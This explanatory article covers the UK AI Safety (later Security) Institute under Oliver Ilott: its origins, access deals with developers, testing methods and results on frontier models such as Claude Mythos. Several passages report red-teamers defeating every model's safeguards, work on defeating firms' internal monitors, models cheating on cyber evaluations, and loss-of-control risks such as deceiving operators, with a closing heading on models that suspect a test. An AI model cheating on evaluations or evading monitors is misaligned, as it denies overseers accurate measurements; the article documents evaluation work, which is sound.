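# Oliver Ilott on the UK AI Safety Institute's mission and its testing of frontier models

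## Who Ilott is and what he said the institute was for

Oliver (Ollie) Ilott is a British civil servant and the founding director of the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and both names are abbreviated AISI. In November 2024, when the institute was a year old, Ilott and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, published an article about its purpose, *Our First Year*. They wrote that AI safety "isn't sci-fi". They argued that if people fear a powerful model might help with cyberattacks, resist human control or manipulate whole populations, someone should measure the risk, and the debate should rest on the measurements. They wrote that the institute's mission was "to equip governments with an empirical understanding of the safety of advanced AI systems".

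The institute's main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well the developer's safeguards stop it from helping with harmful requests. The institute concentrates on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Ilott's known public record is small and consists mostly of the article. Because he wrote it with Leung, its arguments belong to them both, and an outsider cannot tell who contributed which. Two event listings also name him, but neither is evidence of what he said. The AI Standards Hub, a British project on standards for AI, listed him on a panel about good practice for large general-purpose models on 18 March 2025. London Tech Week's speaker page, *Ollie Ilot* (the organisers' spelling), advertised him for June 2026.

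### From taskforce to institute

The institute grew out of a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. In May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street and, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), got each of them to agree that British officials could test new models before release. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became the taskforce's chair in June. The taskforce was housed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then had roughly 1,500 civil servants, one of whom was a frontier AI researcher who had paused a PhD to be there. Hogarth described this in the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), where he also wrote that he wanted the taskforce because, without tests by a neutral third party, AI companies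 would be "marking their own homework". Sunak was still using the phrase three years later, in an interview for The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

Sunak then hosted the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the US and China, signed a declaration on the risks of AI, and nine leading companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release. Hogarth (2024) recounted in *AI Safety Institute*, his third progress report, that ministers responded by turning the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which had a larger mission and would last longer.

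The founding paper is DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). In it the department defined the mission as minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI", and gave the institute three functions. It would evaluate advanced AI systems, drive basic research on AI safety, and help information to pass between companies, governments, academics and the public. For the early evaluations DSIT named four areas:

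- abilities that malicious users could exploit, for example in cybercrime or in biology and chemistry
- effects on society, including bias, discrimination and damage to democracy
- the safety and security of the systems themselves, including their safeguards
- loss of human control, through abilities such as deceiving operators or self-copying

DSIT said the institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". It would not designate any system as safe or be responsible for a company's decision to release one. Under the paper's definition, an evaluation is not a pass/fail test. The department hoped for better-informed decisions in government and industry and an early warning of the most worrying risks.

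### Ilott's career

Ilott came to the institute from central government. He began as a researcher at the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works. From 2017 to 2020 he was a civil servant leading teams on the Brexit negotiations and legislation. He ran the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team in the first year of the pandemic, then moved to 10 Downing Street as deputy principal private secretary, the official in charge of the Prime Minister's domestic affairs team.

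Hogarth announced Ilott as director of the taskforce in September 2023, praising his record of building teams and his "General Groves" energy, a reference to the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project. The Frontier AI Taskforce report described Ilott as the head of the civil service staff, while the technical leadership came from universities and AI companies. Leung, his later co-author, had led the governance team at OpenAI.

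He ran the institute until August 2025, when he became interim director general for AI at DSIT. In that post he was responsible for the institute and "AI opportunities", according to his official biography, DSIT's *Ollie Ilott*. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, became the institute's interim director in his place, as Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* first reported. In August 2026 Ilott moved to lead the Prime Minister's new AI Taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). This is a different body from the 2023 taskforce.

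### Why government needs its own experts

Ilott and Leung reasoned roughly as follows. The gravest risks from AI are the "sober responsibility of governments". Many fears about these risks amount to claims about what a particular model can do, which people can test. The results go out of date as models get more powerful "quarter by quarter", so the state needs permanent staff and tools rather than a single expert review. Current results give ministers a basis for deciding "if, when and how to intervene".

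They wrote less about why the state should do the testing itself rather than pay someone else to do it. DSIT had given fuller reasons a year earlier. Developers tested their own models without a common standard, and nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests also require secret knowledge about weapons, which only governments hold. Leung also made a democratic argument, telling TIME that a public-interest body that represents people should make pivotal decisions about AI, and that governments are the only legitimate source of such decisions.

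The point about secret knowledge is the hardest of these to answer. The point about verification applies equally to an independent non-profit such as ARC Evals, which had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release and which the taskforce took on as a partner in 2023. But a contractor's report is of limited use to a department where almost nobody can judge it, as was the case at DSIT when Hogarth arrived.

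Measuring a model is also different from measuring a risk. Hogarth acknowledged this six months before the article, writing in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* that many of the risks come from the setting in which people deploy a model, so the government also has to ask how resilient society is. Ilott and Leung did mention research on harms to society, but their slogan about measurement fits a model's abilities much better than it fits those wider effects.

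### A "start-up in government"

Ilott and Leung described the institute as a "cutting-edge start-up in government", with the speed of a technology company and the expertise and gravity of the state. The phrase came from Hogarth, who called the taskforce a "start-up inside government" in September 2023 and was referring mostly to hiring.

AI companies paid far more than the civil service could. The taskforce wrote in its second progress report, quoted by Computer Weekly, "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission." Standard recruitment practices also made hiring harder. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, a former member of the institute's staff said that rigid promotion structures frustrate specialists, that security clearance can shut out experts who have not lived long in the UK, and that name-blind recruitment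 can make rare technical talent harder to spot. The institute piloted "class approvals", which let it hire faster while keeping interviews and oversight.

The approach succeeded at least in recruiting people. Hogarth measured this by the team's combined years of experience in frontier AI, which rose from three in June 2023 to more than 50 within eleven weeks and to 168 by January 2024. This figure doesn't measure what the team found out. The number of technical researchers rose from 23 in February 2024 to more than 30 in May, and by November 2026 the AI Security Institute reported over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. Early recruits included Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind, and the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield. Irving has since announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he is leaving to start a non-profit, though he still rates the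 institute highly as a place where research turns into policy.

The "start-up" taskforce was legally and financially an ordinary part of central government. It belonged to DSIT, followed the usual Treasury spending controls, and answered to Parliament through the department's ministers.

### The three lines of work

Ilott and Leung divided the institute's first-year work into three parts. One was to become the leading authority on assessing models. The institute had built evaluations for cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves), safeguards and effects on society. It had tested 16 models, some before release under voluntary arrangements with the developers. Ilott and Leung stressed that the results were not "government safety certificates".

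Another was a set of global standards. No country can make AI safe alone, they argued, because people all over the world use a model wherever its developer is based. Governments should therefore agree in advance which harms concern them and which detection methods they accept, so that if the risks grow they can respond by "reflex" rather than having to negotiate first.

The institute's remaining line of work was to increase the amount of research that other people do. It invited outside collaborators, offered bounties for new evaluations, funded work on systemic risks and gave away its testing software, Inspect.

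Much of this was already in the founding paper. In its foreword, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, promised to move the discussion from the "speculative and philosophical" towards the "scientific and empirical", so the empirical mission was government policy before Ilott and Leung described it. They did change its audience. The mission in 2023 was to spare the UK and humanity from surprise, but in 2024 it was to inform governments, which would then have to act.

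Ilott and Leung changed the third of DSIT's functions most. The department had pictured the institute as a trusted go-between and had suggested a channel for academics and the public to report harms from AI systems already in use. Ilott and Leung replaced that channel with international red lines, which are thresholds of dangerous ability that governments would define in advance. Their article does not mention bias and discrimination, which DSIT had listed by name; the closest phrase is "the impacts on society". It also does not repeat that the institute is not a regulator. Ilott and Leung welcomed the new Labour government's plan to give the institute a basis in statute, which they said would bring it "power and independence".

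### The change of name

Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The official reason, given in the government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, was that "security" better reflects a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth said its focus had been on security from the start. The press release has no statement from Ilott, who was director at the time.

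Ten days later Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the name matched the priorities the team had "always focused on". This is only partly right, because DSIT had included biased outputs and systemic discrimination in the list of early evaluations. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the new position a significant departure from the original mandate. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, had expressed disappointment.

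But the narrowing had begun well before the institute was renamed. In February 2024 Hogarth described its work on society as a study of how people use AI systems and how using them affects people, with no mention of bias, and the anniversary article described it in the same way. The renaming therefore made official a choice the institute had largely made already, and added crime to its remit. Loss of control remained part of that remit. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from the people who misuse them. The institute's current research areas still include alignment (whether AI systems behave as their makers intend), along with human influence and the resilience of society.

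### The move to the centre of government

On 24 July 2026 Andy Burnham's government set up the AI Taskforce that Ilott now leads as an official. Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs it, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, leads it politically. Ministers said in the same announcement, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, that responsibility for the institute "will move" to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. In August UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) described DSIT as scrapped, but the institute's website still named it as the parent department in November.

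The move brings the institute closer to the Prime Minister and puts it in the same office as a taskforce whose job is to spread AI through public services and the economy. Ilott already had both briefs at DSIT from August 2025, but his own work is now mainly on adoption.

Neither of the people who wrote the 2024 article still runs the institute. Henry de Zoete, a technology founder and former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, became director in August 2026, when Beaumont returned to GCHQ. Nate Burnikell, who had been at the organisation since it was a taskforce, became chief strategy officer. The institute published the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on 30 November, and de Zoete and Burnikell signed it as directors. Leung stepped down as chief technology officer at the end of September and is now vice-chair, as the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung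 appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) sets out. Hogarth is still the chair.

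## Getting access to models before release

A government can test a model before release only if the developer gives it early access, which no British law requires. Ilott and Leung wrote in November 2024 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among the companies that had worked with the institute to test their most advanced models. They said the institute had tested 16 models in its first year. It also regularly evaluated public models to get a snapshot of what AI could do, so the 16 may include models it could test without permission.

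Two months later TIME counted at least three frontier models that the institute had tested before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed the tests in documents released with the models. The Gemini test was not publicly known until three people with knowledge of it spoke to the magazine. Two of them said the testers had found no significant new risks.

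By October 2025 the total had passed 30. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, gave that figure in a written answer to Parliament, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He said the institute tested models both before and after deployment, but did not give separate figures for each. The total is therefore a poor measure of how early companies give the institute access, though it is a fair measure of how much testing the institute does.

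### What "early or priority access" came to mean

Sunak announced at a technology conference in June 2023 that the companies had committed to give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". Britain was the first country to get such an agreement. According to TIME, officials had negotiated the wording with the companies but not the technical details, and a small team in Downing Street was still working out what the phrase meant. The government might receive the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. It might run the models on its own computers, which would be secure enough for tests involving nuclear secrets or biological weapons. Or it might get only a link to a model on the company's machines, where the company could watch the tests.

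The government began by asking for the models' weights. Whoever holds them can run a model without its developer and inspect its inner workings. The companies would not consider this. The weights were their most valuable intellectual property, they had spent millions of dollars protecting them from theft, and if they gave them to one government, others would ask for the same, including undemocratic ones. A chat interface soon proved to be enough for the tests the officials wanted to run. They dropped the request and admitted in private that making it had been a mistake.

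That left the problem of being watched. Some researchers worried that a company that could see the tests might adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour and pass them. The two sides settled on terms:

- The companies would keep no logs of the institute's tests on their servers.
- Individual testers would not have to identify themselves.
- The testers would not type classified information into the models.

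Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that the institute worked within the last of these terms by asking models about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. He argued that a model that can design advanced experiments with a harmless virus can do the same with a dangerous one.

These terms weaken one of the original arguments for a government tester, which was that only governments hold the secret knowledge some tests require. Officials can still use that knowledge to choose the questions and judge the answers, but they cannot enter it into the model directly. Outsiders would also find it hard to check the promise about logs, because the company owns the servers.

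### What each form of access lets a tester examine

A tester with ordinary access, through a chat window or an API, can see how a model responds to requests. The tester can measure the model's knowledge, set it long tasks to carry out by itself, and try to get past its safeguards with prompts. But if the model refuses to plan a cyberattack, the refusal doesn't show whether it is capable of carrying one out.

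To separate the two, the tester needs a version with the safeguards off, which only the developer can supply. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the institute tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Some companies have gone further and let the institute test their own defences. The AI Security Institute's list of publications, *Updates on AISI's work*, includes a July 2026 article on attempts to defeat the internal monitors of frontier AI companies.

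With the weights, researchers could also study the computations inside a model, or retrain it to see what behaviour results. Irving told TIME in January 2025 that becoming more confident that a model lacked dangerous behaviour would take far more resources, and that some of the necessary experiments could probably happen only at the companies. At that time, the institute lacked the access, infrastructure and expertise to study frontier weights. Irving said, "We will ask again, more intensely, if we need that access in the future."

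The institute can download open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, and test them as it likes without asking for access. But these models are not the most advanced. In 2026 the AI Security Institute found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. So the models the institute can test most thoroughly matter less for early warning.

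A tester can't learn from any of this how a developer made the model. The Star reported that, as of May 2026, the institute's researchers did not receive information about how the top models are trained. Such information could show, for instance, whether a model behaves well in tests because its developer trained it on similar tests.

### The "world's first" pre-deployment test

Ilott made a larger claim about access in No10 Innovation Fellows' *Testimonials*, a page for a scheme that places technology specialists in government teams. He praised a fellow on the institute's cyber team for leading its work on "the world's first pre-deployment testing of a frontier AI system", but did not name the model or give a date. The most likely candidate is Gemini Ultra, the earliest of the three models that TIME named. It was released to the public in February 2024, the month in which the AI Security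 Institute reported that its pre-deployment testing had begun.

Taken literally, the claim is wrong. The non-profit ARC Evals tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before the model's release in March 2023, eight months before the institute existed. ARC Evals looked for signs that the model could copy itself and acquire resources, which is close to the "loss of control" risk on the institute's list.

The claim does seem to hold for governments. Britain had the first agreement of this kind, and the institute's American counterpart did not sign its own with OpenAI and Anthropic until August 2024, according to TIME. Ilott made the claim while thanking a colleague, and he may have meant only "the first by a government."

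### Depending on goodwill

A tester that relies on a company for access to its next model has a reason to go easy on the current one. TIME reported that during the dispute over the weights, officials thought it far more important to keep the companies friendly than to antagonise them and risk losing access altogether. Irving told the magazine that the institute wanted to stay on good terms with the companies, and that a purely voluntary system left it little choice. The government also has a reason to be cautious, because ministers are counting on the industry for growth and the same companies can expand or withdraw it. The magazine wrote that the institute could, from one angle, look like a taxpayer-funded helper to companies that decide by themselves what to release.

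The Star reported that the institute's staff had found major safety gaps in every leading model they had tested, which doesn't look like the work of a timid tester. This evidence isn't conclusive, because outsiders cannot know what the institute chose not to ask for. But it suggests that the companies will tolerate bad news, and they have a practical reason to. When the institute's red team breaks through a model's safeguards, it gives the company the details, and the company tries to fix the flaw.

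The better defence of the voluntary system is that it worked when there was no alternative. In 2023 neither British nor American law gave governments the right to examine a frontier model before release. Sunak got a promise of access in one meeting, and the institute was testing unreleased models within months of its launch. Access also grew. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute reported on a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, and in April 2026 it was the only government body outside the US to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credited the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests.

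The institute's arrangements with the main developers are still voluntary, and they differ in scope. The AI Security Institute lists these:

| Company | Arrangement | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary collaboration on the security of their models | September 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | A memorandum of understanding on research, which widened an existing partnership | December 2025 |
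| Microsoft | Collaboration on evaluating high-risk capabilities, testing safeguards and making society more resilient | May 2026 |

The institute also has a partnership with its American counterpart, formed in April 2024, under which the two agreed to share access to models.

### The American request of September 2026

Most of the discussion of goodwill had concerned the companies, but in September 2026 the obstacle was the US government. Early that month Anthropic left the institute out of the testing of its new model, Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so before a release, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). The company made the model available only to a group of American organisations and said it was working with the US government to widen access.

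On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until American agencies had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, cited a senior US official who said the administration wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners saw the models. The official added that this was the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

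The administration then changed its mind. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that developers could again give Britain early access, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption began earlier for Anthropic's models, with Mythos 5.1.

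When a model goes on general release, a delay like this means the institute loses its early warning, but it can still test the public version afterwards. It didn't have that option with Mythos 5.1. TIME had pointed to the risk in January 2025, when it noted that the American institute might be better placed to secure the most powerful models for itself alone "should it come to that". Cavanaugh and Camilleri concluded that the institute can no longer count on privileged access. They advised it to build up other kinds of work, such as helping British firms that test AI systems commercially and leading research on ways to verify what AI agents do.

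### What became of the plan for a law

Ilott and Leung had hoped for something firmer than goodwill, so they welcomed Labour's plan to establish the institute through an Act of Parliament. They expected the Act to bring "power and independence" and to make clear to developers, for the long term, how they should work with the institute.

Parliament could make the institute independent of ministers but leave developers free to refuse it access to their models. Or it could require developers to submit models to a body that remained part of a department. Ilott and Leung did not say which powers they wanted. Labour's election promise of "binding regulation" for the few companies that develop the most powerful models suggested that access would be compulsory.

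Ministers backed away from the plan without formally cancelling it. In July 2025 an MP or peer asked whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers. According to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Feryal Clark, a junior minister at DSIT, replied that the existing expert regulators should regulate most AI systems "at the point of use". Her answer didn't mention the institute and fitted the question badly, because the institute's purpose is to examine models before they are put to use. In October 2025 another parliamentary question was about making pre-deployment tests mandatory. In the reply that gave the figure of over 30 models, Narayan described the institute's "voluntary collaboration" with developers but did not assess the idea.

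The law did not change in 2026, although the government's tone did. Narayan (2026), by then in the cabinet, said in a speech on 12 October, the day after the Telegraph's report, "We will legislate wherever necessary", but added that the government would not rely on law alone (*Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). The next day Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, described the programme as including "tweaks to legislation". According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the institute still had no legal power in mid-November to compel a company to share a model. Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that he wanted a G20 agreement on AI in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

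A British law would have limits too. Parliament could make early testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would give the institute leverage over any company that wants British customers. But the law would have had little effect on Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organisations. And if Washington asked a company to hold a model back, the company would have to refuse one government or the other.

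Still, the precedent Narayan chose supports Ilott and Leung. He opened his speech with the factory inspectorate of 1833, whose four inspectors were responsible for thousands of mills, to show that laws achieve little without expert institutions to enforce them. But those inspectors had a legal right to enter the mills, whereas the institute, despite having far more expertise, needs developers' permission to test their models before release.

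## Testing the models and what the results can show

Once the institute has a model, it runs what Ilott and Leung called evaluation "suites", because "there is no one test which is the test". The suites combine three methods. Automated benchmarks put hundreds of questions to a model to gauge its abilities quickly. In red-teaming, specialists in a particular threat probe the model in depth. Human uplift studies measure whether people do a task better with the model's help than without it. Ilott and Leung gave each method only one sentence, and most of the detail is in AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, three weeks before their article.

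### How each method works

For some automated tests, experts in a subject such as biology write open-ended questions and a marking scheme. The model answers, and another AI model marks the answers against the scheme. Testers calibrate this automatic marker against scores from human experts. Other automated tests are practical, such as "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the model gets software tools and has to find a piece of text, the flag, hidden in a target computer system. A program can score the attempt, since the model either finds the flag or doesn't.

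Automated tests are broad and easy to repeat, but they don't resemble the way people use a model. Automatic marking can also be wrong, and testers may fail to bring out everything the model can do. For these reasons, AISI warned against making strong claims based on automated tests alone.

Red-teaming comes closer to real use. Experts may start from a scenario, such as a specific crime, and check whether the model helps with each step, or they may start from a broad goal (the institute's example is "make a lot of money") and see how far the model gets. They can follow up on a half-useful answer, which isn't possible with a fixed list of questions. But their time is expensive, so red-teaming covers fewer subjects, and they usually try each scenario only once. After a single failure, they can't tell whether the model always fails or fails half the time.

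An uplift study resembles a clinical trial. The participants, often novices or computer science undergraduates, stand in for the people who might misuse a model. Some use the model while others use existing tools such as internet search, and the researchers compare how well the groups do. Of all the methods, this one comes closest to showing whether a model makes people more capable of causing harm, which is what a government wants to know. But these studies are slow and hard to design well, and the institute can't run one for every subject. The researchers also can't ask people to do something dangerous, so they choose a harmless substitute, and the usefulness of the result depends on how closely that task resembles the dangerous one.

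### Why the institute combines them

A developer about to release a model will not wait months for results. In 2024 the institute was therefore piloting three tiers of testing, in which a worrying or surprising result at one tier triggers the next:

| Tier | What the testers do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many subjects | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting |
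| Standard | Tailored attempts to bring out the model's abilities, new attacks on its safeguards, some expert red-teaming | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming and sometimes an uplift study | Several weeks |

The institute also did as much as it could before the model arrived. Staff designed and reviewed the experiments and drafted the form of the results, including the kinds of headline claims they expected to make. This saves time and makes it harder to choose a flattering or alarming analysis afterwards.

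Tiered testing can fail if the automated tests miss a dangerous ability, because nobody then orders the red-teaming that might have found it. AISI acknowledged this weakness and listed as an open question how far the automated tests can replace more intensive ones. It had also found that a model's performance varies greatly between areas of cyber security, so a low score in one area does not guarantee a low score in another.

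Uplift studies make automated tests more useful because they can show what level of ability gives people real help. Automated tests can then check each new model for that level. Without the uplift study, testers would know that a model had scored 60% on a set of biology questions but not whether a model with that score was dangerous.

### Why a good result is not a safety certificate

The institute would not declare a model safe even after a full set of tests. Ilott and Leung denied that the tests were "government safety certificates" and added, "We never endorse the safety of a particular AI model." The institute had explained why in *Early lessons*, which called the science "too nascent" for certification. Irving similarly told TIME that the science was not strong enough to "confidently rule out all risks". The magazine itself wrote that the institute "can only identify dangers".

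If a model breaks into a computer during a test, that proves it can break into that computer, but a failure doesn't prove that it can't. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have worded the request badly, supplied the wrong tools or stopped too early.

The institute has measured how much test results depend on the testers' own effort. In 2025 its staff spent two weeks improving a leading model's scaffold, the software and instructions that let it use tools and work in steps. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records that the model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, though the model itself had not changed. In 2026 the institute also found that raising the usual cap on computing power changes how capable AI agents appear and how fast the most advanced AI seems to be improving.

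Statistics would limit the conclusions even if the testers did everything right. Here is an invented example, which does not describe any real test. Suppose that testers ask a model to do something dangerous 300 times, that the attempts are independent, and that all 300 fail. The 95% upper bound on the model's true success rate, *p*, is the value at which a run of 300 failures would have only a 5% chance of happening:

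(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.01

The testers can therefore rule out success rates much above 1%, but a 1% rate would still mean 10,000 successes in a million attempts, and a popular model can receive a million requests quickly. To rule out rates much above one in a million, the testers would need about three million failures in a row.

The institute's samples are usually much smaller than 300. For most results in the *Trends Report*, it ran each task ten times per model, and ten failures at one task leave an upper bound of about 26%. Running many different tasks helps, because a model that fails all of them probably lacks the general skill. But the calculation applies only to attempts like those the testers made. Real users may try methods the testers never thought of, and they can share whatever works.

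A model's success on a test can also be misleading. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that passes by exploiting a flaw in the test has not shown the skill the test was meant to measure. Testers therefore need to check how a model succeeded before they count the success, but this is easier than proving that a model can't do something.

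### What the tests have found

In December 2025 the institute published its first overview of results, the *Trends Report*, which drew on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9% of cyber tasks at "apprentice" level, which the institute defines as one to three years' professional experience. By the time of the report, the best models completed 50% on average. In 2025 the institute also tested the first model that could complete an "expert" task, which typically requires more than ten years' experience.

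These figures support Ilott and Leung's claim that models were getting more powerful "quarter by quarter". But they come from controlled tasks, and AISI cautioned that scores might not carry over to real settings, where cost, delay and the difficulty of fitting a model into other systems matter. AISI also thought it might be underestimating the models, partly because it often couldn't retrain them to bring out their abilities.

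In one uplift test, people without expertise tried to write a protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for recovering a virus. The odds of producing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet. The confidence interval ran from 2.8 to 7.9, so the effect is large even at the low end.

Multiplying the odds of success by 4.7 multiplies the success rate by less than that. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for instance, the rate with the models would be about 54%, which is less than three times as high. Someone also still has to carry out a feasible protocol in a laboratory, and AISI had weaker evidence on that step. In its internal studies, novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed, but the more determined participants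 may have asked more questions.

The results on safeguards fit the asymmetry. The institute's red team defeated every system's safeguards, but the best-defended systems took far more expert effort than the others. Protection also varied widely between companies and between kinds of harmful request. Making attacks harder is an improvement, but it doesn't show that a safeguard is secure.

### The evaluation of Mythos

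In April 2026 the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. Before April 2025, no model could complete any task at that level.

Capture-the-flag tasks test skills one at a time, while a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines. To test models under more realistic conditions, the institute had built "cyber ranges", simulated networks for a model to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover, and the institute estimated that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, and it did so in three of its ten attempts.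 It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access to them. But the range had no defenders who might notice and respond, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, which gives only a rough estimate of its success rate. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

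Mythos Preview failed on another range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control systems. The institute concluded little from this about the model's skill with industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computer parts of the range. The institute also expected better results with more computing power, since the model was still making progress on the ranges when it reached its computing limit.

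This caution was justified within about a month. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six when the institute tested it. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck, but the Cooling Tower result shows that a model can solve it. The April failure on Cooling Tower may have accurately reflected the version tested then, but anyone who had treated it as evidence about Mythos in general would have been wrong by mid-May.

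The institute's estimates of the trend went out of date almost as fast. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

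### Does an ability in a test mean harm in use?

The Ada Lovelace Institute objected to this whole approach in *Safety first?* (May 2024), six months before Ilott and Leung's article. It argued mainly that no one can evaluate a model's safety "in a vacuum", because harm depends on the setting and on how people behave around the system. When regulators assess a drug or an aircraft engine, they know fairly well how people will use it. But a general-purpose model can end up in thousands of products, and testing the model reveals very little about the safety of any one of them.

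The researchers also complained that developers can game a test, for example by training the model on the questions, and can change a model after the test. Even a small change may have unpredictable effects or undo a safety feature, so the institute might approve of one version while the public used another. The researchers wanted the institute to work with sector regulators on testing products in context, and wanted both the institute and the regulators to have the power to block unsafe releases. Andrew Strait, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, said in ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute* that the tests are useful but that policymakers should be wary of relying on them alone.

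The Mythos results bear out the complaint about versions, and a later argument over the same model gives some support to the main objection. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reported sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is evidence that a high score does not directly result in harm, but it is weak evidence that the ability is harmless, because safeguards may have held attackers back or attackers may have needed more time.

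Hogarth had already conceded that risk depends partly on the setting. AISI went further in *Early lessons*, writing that test results do not become assessments of risk without "risk modelling", which means tracing the steps by which an ability could lead to real harm. Still, there is no good alternative to testing the model itself for an early warning. There are no users to study before release, and an ability such as finding flaws in software is likely to carry over into many of the products that companies later build on the model.

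The institute's best reply is that it also studies AI in use, as in its work on politics. In laboratory-style experiments, larger models were better at changing people's opinions. To find out whether chatbots were misleading voters in practice, the researchers surveyed nearly 2,500 British voters and found that 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had used AI to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. They then ran randomised trials comparing chatbots with ordinary internet search. Both increased belief in accurate information and reduced belief in misinformation, by almost exactly the same amount. The institute noted that other studies had reached different conclusions.

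Here the institute found that the ability was growing but saw no sign of the harm people feared from it, which is the gap the Ada Lovelace Institute had described. The institute has since studied 177,000 tools that AI agents use, to learn what tasks people give them. This kind of research answers the criticism that the institute looks only at models in isolation. But it gives a hospital or a school little help in deciding whether a particular AI product is safe to buy, and that kind of help is closer to what the Ada Lovelace Institute was asking for.

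### When a model suspects a test

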